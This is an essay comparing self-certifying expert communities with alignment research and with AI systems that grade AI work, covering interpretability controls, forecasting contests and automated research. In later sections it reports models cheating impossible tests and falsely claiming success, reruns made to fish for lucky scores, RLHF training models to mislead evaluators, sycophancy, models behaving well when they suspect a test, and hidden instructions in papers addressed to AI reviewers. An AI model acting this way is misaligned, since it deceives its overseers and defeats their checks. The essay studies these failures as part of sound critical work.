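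Tests had more effect when somebody outside the community could act on the results. A judge had to respond when DNA excluded a prisoner. The French health authority could put psychoanalysis on its list of methods not recommended for autism. The Lime Street test fire changed minds faster than most experiments because prosecutors had commissioned it and had to decide whether to continue the case. Even after that, investigators elsewhere kept using the old signs of arson.

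### The objection from hindsight

All four communities are in this comparison because historians or scientists already doubted them, so the features they share may be just as common in communities that were right.

Suppose 20 of 100 self-certifying communities are badly wrong. All 20 have ready explanations for their failures, but so do 60 of the 80 sound ones. Of the 80 communities with such explanations, 25% are badly wrong, which is hardly more than the 20% in the whole group. Somebody who studied only the 20 that are wrong would find these explanations every time and might take them for a warning sign. The psychologist who remembers only the suspicious patients with odd eyes makes the same mistake.

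Scientists in sound fields also protect their theories. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position he had predicted. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unknown planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were reasonable ways to protect Newton's theory, because other astronomers could check them by looking for the planet.

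Practitioners without formal tests have also been right. People in parts of Africa and Asia protected themselves against smallpox by deliberately infecting healthy people with material from a mild case, long before anybody counted the results. Boston tried the method in the 1721 epidemic, partly on the testimony of Onesimus, an enslaved African. Its best-known opponent, William Douglass, was the only physician in town with a medical degree. About 2% of those inoculated died, compared with about 14% of those who caught smallpox naturally. The two groups differed in other ways, but the gap was large.

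### Telling them apart beforehand

An outsider who doesn't know the outcome can most easily check whether members give the same answer when they judge the same case separately. Astrologers and forensic dentists often disagreed, while pure mathematicians, who have proof in place of experiment, would mostly agree. The check works better for finding bad methods than for confirming good ones, because people can share a mistake, as the Chapmans' students did with the drawings.

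Another useful test is whether someone who rejects the central method can still qualify. Geynes could not until he recanted. Agreement is much stronger evidence when separately trained teams reach the same result by different methods, as the drug study suggests.

When members explain a failure, an outsider can ask what else would be true if the explanation were correct, and whether anyone has checked. Alison's claim that diseases had changed implied that strong, healthy patients with pneumonia would still do badly without bleeding, but Bennett's cases suggested that such patients did not do badly. Analysts who attributed a patient's "no" to resistance rarely said what answer would count as evidence against their interpretation.

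Forensic dentistry shows why outsiders should assess each method separately instead of the whole profession. The same certificate covers identifying bodies from dental records and comparing bite marks, which makes the two look equally reliable. Identifications can be checked against fingerprints or DNA, and researchers can easily test examiners with X-rays of known people. But dentists with that certificate did poorly on known-answer tests of bite marks and seldom learned the truth in real bite-mark cases.

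These signs were drawn from only a few cases, so they need to be tested on others. A researcher could take a list of occupations from a year such as 1950, score each one on these signs without looking up its later history, and then check how well the scores predicted which methods survived testing. Psychoanalysis would be a hard case because it does badly on almost every sign, yet a shorter therapy derived from it helps many patients.

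## Whether alignment research could become such a community

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody knows yet how it will turn out, so anyone who compares it with the four historical communities must do so without hindsight.

Some alignment researchers train and test the AI models that people already use. Others study dangers that far more capable systems might pose, such as a model that behaves well only while someone is watching. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the aim as reducing the risk of catastrophes such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. Its researchers concede there that it is hard to find concrete work to do today, since AI will have transformed the world before such a catastrophe could happen.

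Physicians could have tested whether bleeding worked by counting deaths, but people trying to prevent a single future catastrophe have no comparable outcomes to count. If the catastrophe never happens, they still won't know whether their work prevented it or the danger never existed.

### Who decides what is good work

Alignment researchers publish experiments, software, tests of AI models, mathematical results and essays. They don't need a licence, so newcomers depend on jobs, grants and reputation. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from about 2025 in the online AI publication Transformer, describes how people get these.

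MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, is a well-known way into alignment research. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Government agencies fund little of this work, so most non-profits in the field rely on donors, many of them tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for advanced AI. The article criticises a circle that includes this donor, which is also Transformer's main funder.

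AI companies judge their own researchers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Another former researcher there said that claims about the benefits of AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its harms.

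Many researchers also post their work on LessWrong, a public forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment for a living isn't enough. The Alignment Forum is the field's closest equivalent to London's College of Physicians, though people it turns away can immediately publish elsewhere.

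Ordinary peer review matters less in alignment research than in most sciences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences and journals. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

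### A field drawn to easy problems

In 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compared his colleagues to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. *The Field of AI Alignment* explains how this could happen without anyone being lazy. In its example, Alice spends a few months on the hard problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another kind of work. Bob studies an easier problem and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

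The effect builds up quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. In each grant period, 5% of the first group and 60% of the second have results to show, and funders renew only those people. After one period, the easy problem has 60 of the remaining 65 researchers, or 92%. After two, it has more than 99%. These shares don't depend on how much the easy problem matters, and Wentworth allows that easy work could turn out to be the right work.

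He thinks companies choose ideas much as a prosecutor could keep asking dentists until one declared a match. A company head who wants to build powerful AI quickly, for example, meets two safety thinkers and adopts the views of the one who can be read as permitting it.

Wentworth's account of individual researchers is weaker. He says many glimpse the hard problem, find no way to approach it, flinch, and then make up reasons for doing something easier. If somebody argues them out of one reason, they find another. That may be true of some people, but a researcher with a good reason for choosing the easier problem would look the same to him. Any defence of the work counts as evidence of flinching, much as Freud took Dora's "no" as confirmation of his interpretation. Wentworth admits this is unfair to the people he describes, and he leaves the argument about their research to other essays.

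He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, who he says often see a way into the hard problems immediately, and letting them form a mostly separate community. Outsiders would still need a way to tell whether the community was making real progress or only felt that it was, and its separation would leave fewer people in a position to ask.

### Missing checks and high-status opinion

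*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) explains why progress is so hard to measure. Scientists and engineers usually assume that they can observe what they study, try again after a failure, and put limits on the forces involved. They also assume that the future will resemble the present, that they can study a problem in isolation, and that a system will react predictably when they intervene. Shimi thinks very powerful AI could break all six assumptions.

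Each of the six problems also occurs in some other field. Geologists can't watch the past, and cancers adapt to treatment. Shimi argues that alignment is unusual because it has all six at once and they make one another worse. The Moon programme's engineers succeeded by testing parts until they broke and then fixing them. Alignment researchers who waited to study dangerous systems until they existed would fail if the first serious mistake left no chance to correct it.

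People on the forums have also concluded that if nobody can measure whether research reduces the danger, "good research" comes to mean research that respected researchers praise. Newcomers then earn respect by doing that kind of work and sharing those researchers' views, and later they do the praising. This is very close to Nguyen's runaway echo chamber. One suggestion is to have judges compare anonymous proposals point by point. That would stop them from rewarding famous names, but they could still share a mistaken idea of what a good proposal looks like.

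According to Transformer, many alignment researchers live, work and socialise together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for one popular kind of research misguided and traced it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and certain grantmakers. The article also quotes a team of scientists who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They noted that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the scheming papers. In the drug study by Danchev and colleagues, papers with this kind of overlap agreed with each other more, and their findings were less likely to replicate.

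These facts show that the field could easily mistake agreement for truth, but not how often it has. Transformer's sources mostly thought people handled their conflicts of interest in good faith.

### What can be checked, and how

Alignment research is too varied for a single answer. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For the easiest kind, they only have to see whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they can run experiments or check the mathematics. For conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, those methods settle little and people have to rely on thinking it through. He says humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement on this last kind.

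The table sorts alignment work by the check that applies to it, not by how much thought it took. Relativity was a great feat of thinking, but it counts as normal science because it explained Mercury's orbit and astronomers could test its other predictions.

| Available check | Examples in alignment research | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment or a simple score | Tests of whether a model breaks out of a closed environment, or cheats on tasks | Whether the result will hold for more capable models |
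| Mathematical proof | Theorems about the goals of idealised agents | Whether real AI systems fit the assumptions |
| Argument alone | Forecasts of how people could lose control of AI, and opinions on which problems matter most | The answer itself |

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, and he is optimistic about judging it. He also hopes researchers can use that research to get better at judging conceptual work, for instance by studying how well a way of evaluating answers carries over from questions with known answers to questions without them.

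One study can fall into more than one row. A test of a present model may produce a rate that anyone can recompute, while the claim that the rate is evidence about future models rests on argument. Wentworth's complaint is also conceptual, because no experiment can yet show which problems are important. So choosing what the rest of the field should work on is the part of alignment research most like one of Nguyen's cognitive islands.

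### Incidents and outside tests

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, a forum essay, argues only that safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields. It grants that nobody can safely test a technique on a superintelligent system. But people can now observe much that Shimi could not in 2022, because companies have released AI agents that act on their own.

If an AI agent deletes a customer's files or enters a system it was told to leave alone, the customer can see that without any training in alignment. Researchers can't calculate a failure rate from a list of such incidents, because the list omits those that nobody noticed or reported. Still, the incidents give alignment researchers evidence they didn't produce and can't easily explain away, much as DNA did for forensic dentists.

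Researchers can also measure change from one model to the next. Suppose a company puts each of its models in a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, and counts how often the model reaches outside it. If an older model did so in 40% of scenarios and a newer one in 4%, the drop would be hard to explain unless the company's methods for keeping models inside had some effect.

Groups outside the AI companies can run tests too. METR, a non-profit, evaluates leading AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some before release. Physicians in 1820 had no such outside body to check their results.

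Evaluators outside the companies aren't always outside the community, though. Transformer notes that METR began as a project of a research centre founded by a former OpenAI researcher, and that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. The article also says that the top language models are closed to everyone but their developers, so an outside evaluator can examine only what a company lets it see.

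Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, because a model may recognise them. Carlsmith warns that AI systems could intentionally distort the evidence researchers use to predict the systems' behaviour elsewhere. A model could do this by behaving well whenever it suspected a test.

If a model recognises a share *t* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at a rate *r* otherwise, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of *r*(1 − *t*). Suppose the older model in the sandbox example never recognised a test and the newer one recognised 90% of them. The newer model could then have the same true rate as the older one, 40%, and still score 4%.

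That is an extreme case, since a model may suspect a test without behaving differently. But the sandbox figures alone can't show how much of the drop is real. Testers of the historical methods didn't have this problem, because a bruise in pig skin doesn't change when the examiner suspects an experiment.

### Explaining networks that had learned nothing

Researchers who don't trust a model's behaviour under test would like to look inside it. This work is called interpretability, and one of its main tools failed a test that interpretability researchers devised.

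Each layer of a language model turns every word it processes into a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" out of tens of thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. To score a feature, researchers have an AI model read passages where the feature is active and describe what they have in common. They then have a model use the description to predict where else the feature will be active. A high score means that the description fits the feature, but the feature may still have little to do with what the language model has learned.

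In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, then replaced those numbers with random ones and ran it again. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. This result resembles Geoffrey Dean's finding that reversed horoscopes pleased clients as much as the real ones would have. A control in which every word became fresh random noise scored near chance, so the procedure can give low scores.

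The random and trained networks differed in a way the scores did not reflect. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one particular word or a handful, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues concluded that high scores are not enough to show that a tool has found something the network learned.

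Other researchers discussed the result in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...* ("ELI5" means "explain like I'm five", and "SAE" means sparse autoencoder). Several accepted the finding but attributed it to the scoring. They said features that respond to a single word are the easiest to describe, so random networks score well on trivial features. One recalled that Anthropic had tried a small network with random weights in its first paper on the method, in 2023, and had found many single-word features and others its researchers couldn't make sense of.

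Blaming the scoring has the form of a protective explanation, because it avoids faulting the method. But it also implies that features from random networks should mostly be about single words, and the measurements by Heap and colleagues were consistent with that. Alison's theory that diseases had changed did badly when its implications were checked in a similar way. People who blame the scoring must also concede that the scores they had relied on could not distinguish a learned idea from a common word.

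The dead salmon in the thread's title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Under standard methods, parts of its brain seemed to respond, because nobody had corrected for the number of comparisons. As a defence against such errors, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes routinely running the same analysis on many random copies of a network. If *k* of *B* copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*). With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

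The paper applies this to probes, which are simple programs meant to read information from a network's internal numbers. One probe guessed whether film reviews were positive or negative. It did much better than random guessing at every layer of the trained network, but it did not significantly beat probes on 100 random copies of the network at any layer. Much of the information was already in the words, and random processing had not destroyed it. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers, and probes for the location of places on a map clearly beat them in the final layers.

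Random copies can't solve every problem. The paper gives the example of a tiny network in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input. The output switches on if either part does. A researcher who turns off B will find that A explains everything, and a colleague who turns off A will find that B does. Each has an explanation that fits all their data, much as two schools of therapy can each credit their own theory for the same recoveries. In this network, an experimenter can resolve the disagreement by forcing each part on in turn, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which experiments will be enough.

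In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. In some versions, they set the directions that define the autoencoder's features at random and let training move them only a little. In others, they froze some parts completely. The best of these versions scored close to the normal autoencoder.

| Measure | Normal tool | Partly random tool |
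|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in rebuilding the network's numbers | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many the autoencoders found. In the more realistic version, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth type found 43% of the features.

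The table makes the random tool look slightly better than it is. Versions with fully frozen parts did worse on some measures, scoring about 0.6 for rebuilding the numbers and 0.57 to 0.63 for changing facts. Training therefore adds something, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the measures, not the whole approach. But a researcher who saw only a high score could not have known which kind of tool produced it.

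*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined the field's standard set of benchmarks, which Chanin had helped to write, and advised researchers to stop using two of them. Even the most reliable benchmark did poorly at distinguishing variants of the same design.

The field took about three years to go from Anthropic's first informal control to this audit. Forensic dentists had a known-answer test in 1975 but did not seriously measure their own agreement until four decades later. In 2026 two major conferences, ICLR and ICML, also listed two of the critical papers. The speed was partly due to circumstances. A random network takes almost no computation to make, each of Korznikov's autoencoders took about twelve hours to train on one processor, and no prisoner or patient was waiting for the answer. Critics could also win recognition within the field, whereas John Geynes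 had to recant before the physicians would admit him.

### The historical questions put to alignment research

| Question | Alignment research | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies whom | Employers, funders, mentors and forum members, without a licence | Astrology for the open entry, psychoanalysis for the close personal ties |
| What counts as success | Better test results, and the approval of respected colleagues | Psychoanalysis, where analysts judged improvement |
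| Who pays | AI companies, and donors who worry about AI | Bite-mark comparison, where prosecutors paid |
| How members explain failure | The measure was poor, or researchers avoided the hard problem | Astrology, where the questions were poor |
| Which tests exist | Incidents, tests of present models and random controls, but none on systems that don't exist yet | No close match |
| How members respond | They publish criticism of their own tools, while conceptual disputes go on | Medicine in the time of Louis and Bennett |

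Alignment research most resembles these communities in who pays for it. An AI company needs to be able to say that its product is safe, as a prosecutor needed a dentist who would declare a bite-mark match. A second resemblance is the lack of feedback. A company that holds back a model on its researchers' advice never finds out what the model would have done, so it can't confirm even good advice, just as a Zande traveller who stayed home because of an oracle's warning never learned whether the trip would have gone badly.

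The clearest difference is that alignment researchers can create cases where they know the answer. They can train a flaw into a model and ask teams that don't know what it is to find it, much as the Lime Street investigators could light a fire and then examine the burns. Psychoanalysts had no such test, because they couldn't give a patient a forgotten memory from infancy and see whether a colleague would find it.

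Conceptual alignment research has no answer key, but the field could still measure how far its experts agree. A funder could send the same anonymous proposals to a dozen senior researchers who had not discussed them with one another, and compare their rankings. If the researchers disagreed as widely as the astrologers did over birth charts, most of them could not be good judges of proposals. The funder could conclude less from agreement, because the researchers might all be making the same mistake.

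Alignment research's funders also have differing interests, unlike the people who paid the dentists or the analysts. Donors who give because they fear AI have some reason to favour alarming results, and companies that sell AI have some reason to favour reassuring ones. Goldman could show bias in the cancer-drug studies because some sponsors had no stake in the result. Somebody could make a similar comparison here by counting how often company-funded and donor-funded researchers reported serious problems in the same models. A finding that both groups reported would deserve more trust than one from either alone.

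## Whether expertise produced by AI could become self-certifying

People now ask AI systems for forecasts, medical advice and research papers, and developers often have other AI systems grade the answers. How much anyone should trust those answers depends on how they can be checked. Carlsmith divides alignment research into work that experiments or proofs can settle and work that rests on argument alone, and the same division applies here. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, and an election forecast can be checked against the vote count, but there is no comparable check for an essay on which risks matter most.

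### Forecasts that meet an outcome

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between people and AI bots. According to its analysis of the spring 2026 season, bots answered 297 questions about events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their results on the other questions, because picking them on the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky there.

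For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 50% and the professionals 61%, the bots score about −20.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
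| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the latest gap between the professionals and the bots statistically insignificant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the contest is too imprecise to determine which team was better, but it rules out a gap as large as the one in mid-2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

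A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. This comparison is less direct than the one at Metaculus because the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has estimated how they would do on newer questions.

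These systems earned their ranks through forecasts scored against what happened, not by persuading a judge. An astrologer can stay confident in a reading for life, but a bot's public score falls when it gives a 95% probability to something that doesn't happen.

Not every forecast can be checked against what happens. Scott Alexander (2026) discusses the harder kinds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with the Institute's staff. A conditional forecast predicts, say, the chance of a stock market crash if one party wins an election, and nobody can score it if that party loses. Companies already sell conditional forecasts, although the Institute had found about a year before the post that AI systems did markedly worse on them than on ordinary ones. A causal forecast predicts whether the party's victory would cause the crash, and no observation can settle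 that, because a bad economy could cause both.

The Institute's researchers get round this by using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. This lets them check answers to causal questions, though skill at the game may not carry over to the real economy.

Forecasts about AI have also gone badly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, and AI then solved one. Alexander hopes that AI forecasts could guide policy and grants for AI safety, but their record is worst on the subject of AI. A system's good record on elections and car sales may lead people to trust its answers about AI too, much as a certificate in forensic dentistry covered both dental records and bite marks.

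### Training on approval

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers want correct answers, but the procedure rewards answers that look correct to the people comparing them, so a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a convincing right one.

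In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, and gave human evaluators a few minutes to judge each result. Training raised the share of answers that evaluators accepted, but not the share that were correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by choosing or inventing supporting evidence.

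The team then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. Correctness went up, and evaluators were fooled far less than after the approval training. But approval rose only slightly, and in some cases fell. On the passages, this training did not reward good explanations, so evaluators often marked the answers "unsure". A developer who compared the two kinds of model by approval alone could easily have chosen the one that misled people more.

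These were small models, and the evaluators had little time. But something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered people excessively. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to satisfied users, much as astrologers give more weight to satisfied clients than to failed experiments. Unlike astrologers, OpenAI reversed its decision in less than a week, because users posted examples of praise that anybody could recognise as absurd.

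*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that training AI researchers on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. It also cites developers' own evaluations of recent models on coding tasks that had no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The evaluators could detect this only because they had made the tasks impossible on purpose.

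### The closed loop

Human approval at least comes from outside the machine. People are slow and expensive, though, so developers increasingly use an AI judge, an AI model that grades the work of other models. Anthropic described training on AI feedback in 2022. The process can then run as follows:

1. A model writes many answers to each question.
2. An AI judge grades them.
3. The developer trains the next model on the answers with the highest grades.
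4. The next model writes more answers like those, and may also become the next judge.

The result depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% contain errors the judge usually catches, and 10% contain errors the judge shares. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers, 10% of those with errors it usually catches, and 90% of those with shared errors. Each new model then produces the three kinds of answer in the proportions found among the previous model's accepted answers.

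| Rounds of training | Right answers | Visible errors | Shared errors | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 15% | 78% |
| 2 | 82% | 1% | 17% | 81% |
| 10 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 84% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 64% | 86% |

The answers do improve in the first two rounds, so a developer who checked them then would have good reason to trust the judge. After that the answers get worse, but the judge's grades keep rising. Nguyen describes the same pattern among people as a runaway echo chamber.

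The result depends heavily on the judge's small preference for shared errors. If the judge accepted correct answers and shared errors at the same 90% rate, accuracy would rise to about 86% and stay there. The remaining errors would all be ones the judge couldn't detect, but the model would still be far more accurate than at the start. So it matters a great deal whether real AI judges accept the mistakes of models like themselves more often than correct answers.

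### How AI judges grade their own kind

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that AI judges favoured their own text, and that the judges better at recognising their own text favoured it more. A reader commenting on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a forum post about the finding, suggested a simpler explanation. A judge has to work out its own answer to the question, and two copies of one model will usually reach the same answer, right or wrong. So one copy would approve of the other's mistakes even if it could not tell which model had made them.

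Goldman's arithmetic shows that such approval is weak evidence. Suppose a second copy accepts 90% of the first copy's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the second copy's approval raises that to only 53%. Approval from a different model that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would raise it to 75%.

Recent measurements disagree. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight AI judges on answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did, and favoured answers from its own family of models by about the same amount. Removing the written marking criteria left the bias in place for seven of the eight. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would not solve the problem. The outside judges might also be wrong, so the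 study measured disagreement with them rather than error.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the models judging image-and-text answers favoured their own output, and that models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, mostly favoured one another. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only eight of 20 models favoured their own output. Nine marked their own output down, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of all, and three showed no clear bias.

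*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) challenges the evidence that AI judges favour their own answers. It compared each judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for those of a similarly able model. On one set of maths problems, this comparison removed almost 99% of the apparent favouritism on average. The judges had mostly been unsure which answers were right. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the 11 models still clearly favoured their own answers.

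This is reassuring about whether AI judges favour their own work, but less so about training on their judgments. A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right, for whatever reason, will pass wrong answers into the next round of training. Favouritism would matter more if one judge had to compare the work of rival companies.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compared models with its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the standard expected of an employee. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced colleague would probably have asked whether the experiment's setup had caused them.

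Epoch's follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. People graded the work against a standard they already used for one another, so the results don't depend on an AI judge. But Epoch is one small organisation, and its staff chose both the tasks and the standard.

### Papers that AI writes and AI reviews

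Universities and journals rely on peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated from changes in word use that AI had written or heavily altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for recent AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. In November 2025, Pangram Labs estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference entirely. Pangram sells software that detects AI text, so it gains from high numbers, and such software makes mistakes, but even half that share would be about 8,000 reviews.

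Some authors have tried to exploit this. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, some in white text on a white background.

For Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, Stanford researchers required AI systems to be the main authors and used AI reviewers to judge the submissions before human experts looked at the best ones. The organisers accepted 48 papers, and published the papers and reviews so that people could study how the systems behaved. This makes the conference closer to an experiment in AI certifying AI work than an example of it going wrong.

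STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors and reviewers use AI for its 2027 edition, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video can show that an author understands a theorem, but not that the theorem is true. In mathematics, a computer can verify the proof, but historians and political scientists have no comparable way to check their claims.

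Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Researchers agree on many rules for designing a study, and later data can expose a bad design. But whether a question was worth asking remains a matter of opinion among people who have spent their careers on similar questions.

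### AI systems that do alignment research

Companies hope that AI will take over much of the work of making AI safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most detailed test of this so far in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round safety rules. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

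Several tests measured each fault. A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each test, so the agents couldn't do well by fixing only part of the problem. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on three tests and none on the fourth would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they hid one test for each fault from the agents.

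The best methods beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. They also mostly worked in longer conversations where an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents could improve their score on only one test, the gains did not carry over.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each designing a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had tackled. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues say, because each person submitted one idea and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Random error alone would make the best of 150 equally useless methods look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it is. The hidden tests are better evidence because the agents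 could not pick a method for its lucky score on them.

The methods were judged mostly by tests fixed in advance, some scored by rule and some by AI. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read each method's code before it ran and rejected methods that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and discarded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others had built training data to imitate the tests. The true rate could be higher, because a monitor that uses the same model as the researcher may miss tricks the researcher considers acceptable.

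AI did much worse at a more open task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time. The better one achieved 15% of the paper's gain after adjusting for its slower training. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which they could do because a score existed and they knew what a good one looked like.

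Bowkis and colleagues worry about research without such a score. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so somebody has to judge what the indirect evidence implies. They think this judgment could be badly wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone and every study is sound.

Their argument depends on how the studies are related. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each of which an unsafe model would pass 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model would pass all ten about once in ten million attempts. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets any model through, perhaps because copies of one AI system designed them all. An unsafe model would then pass all ten about 5% of the time. A company that missed the possible flaw would underestimate this risk by a factor of about 500,000, and running another hundred tests with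 the same flaw would not help.

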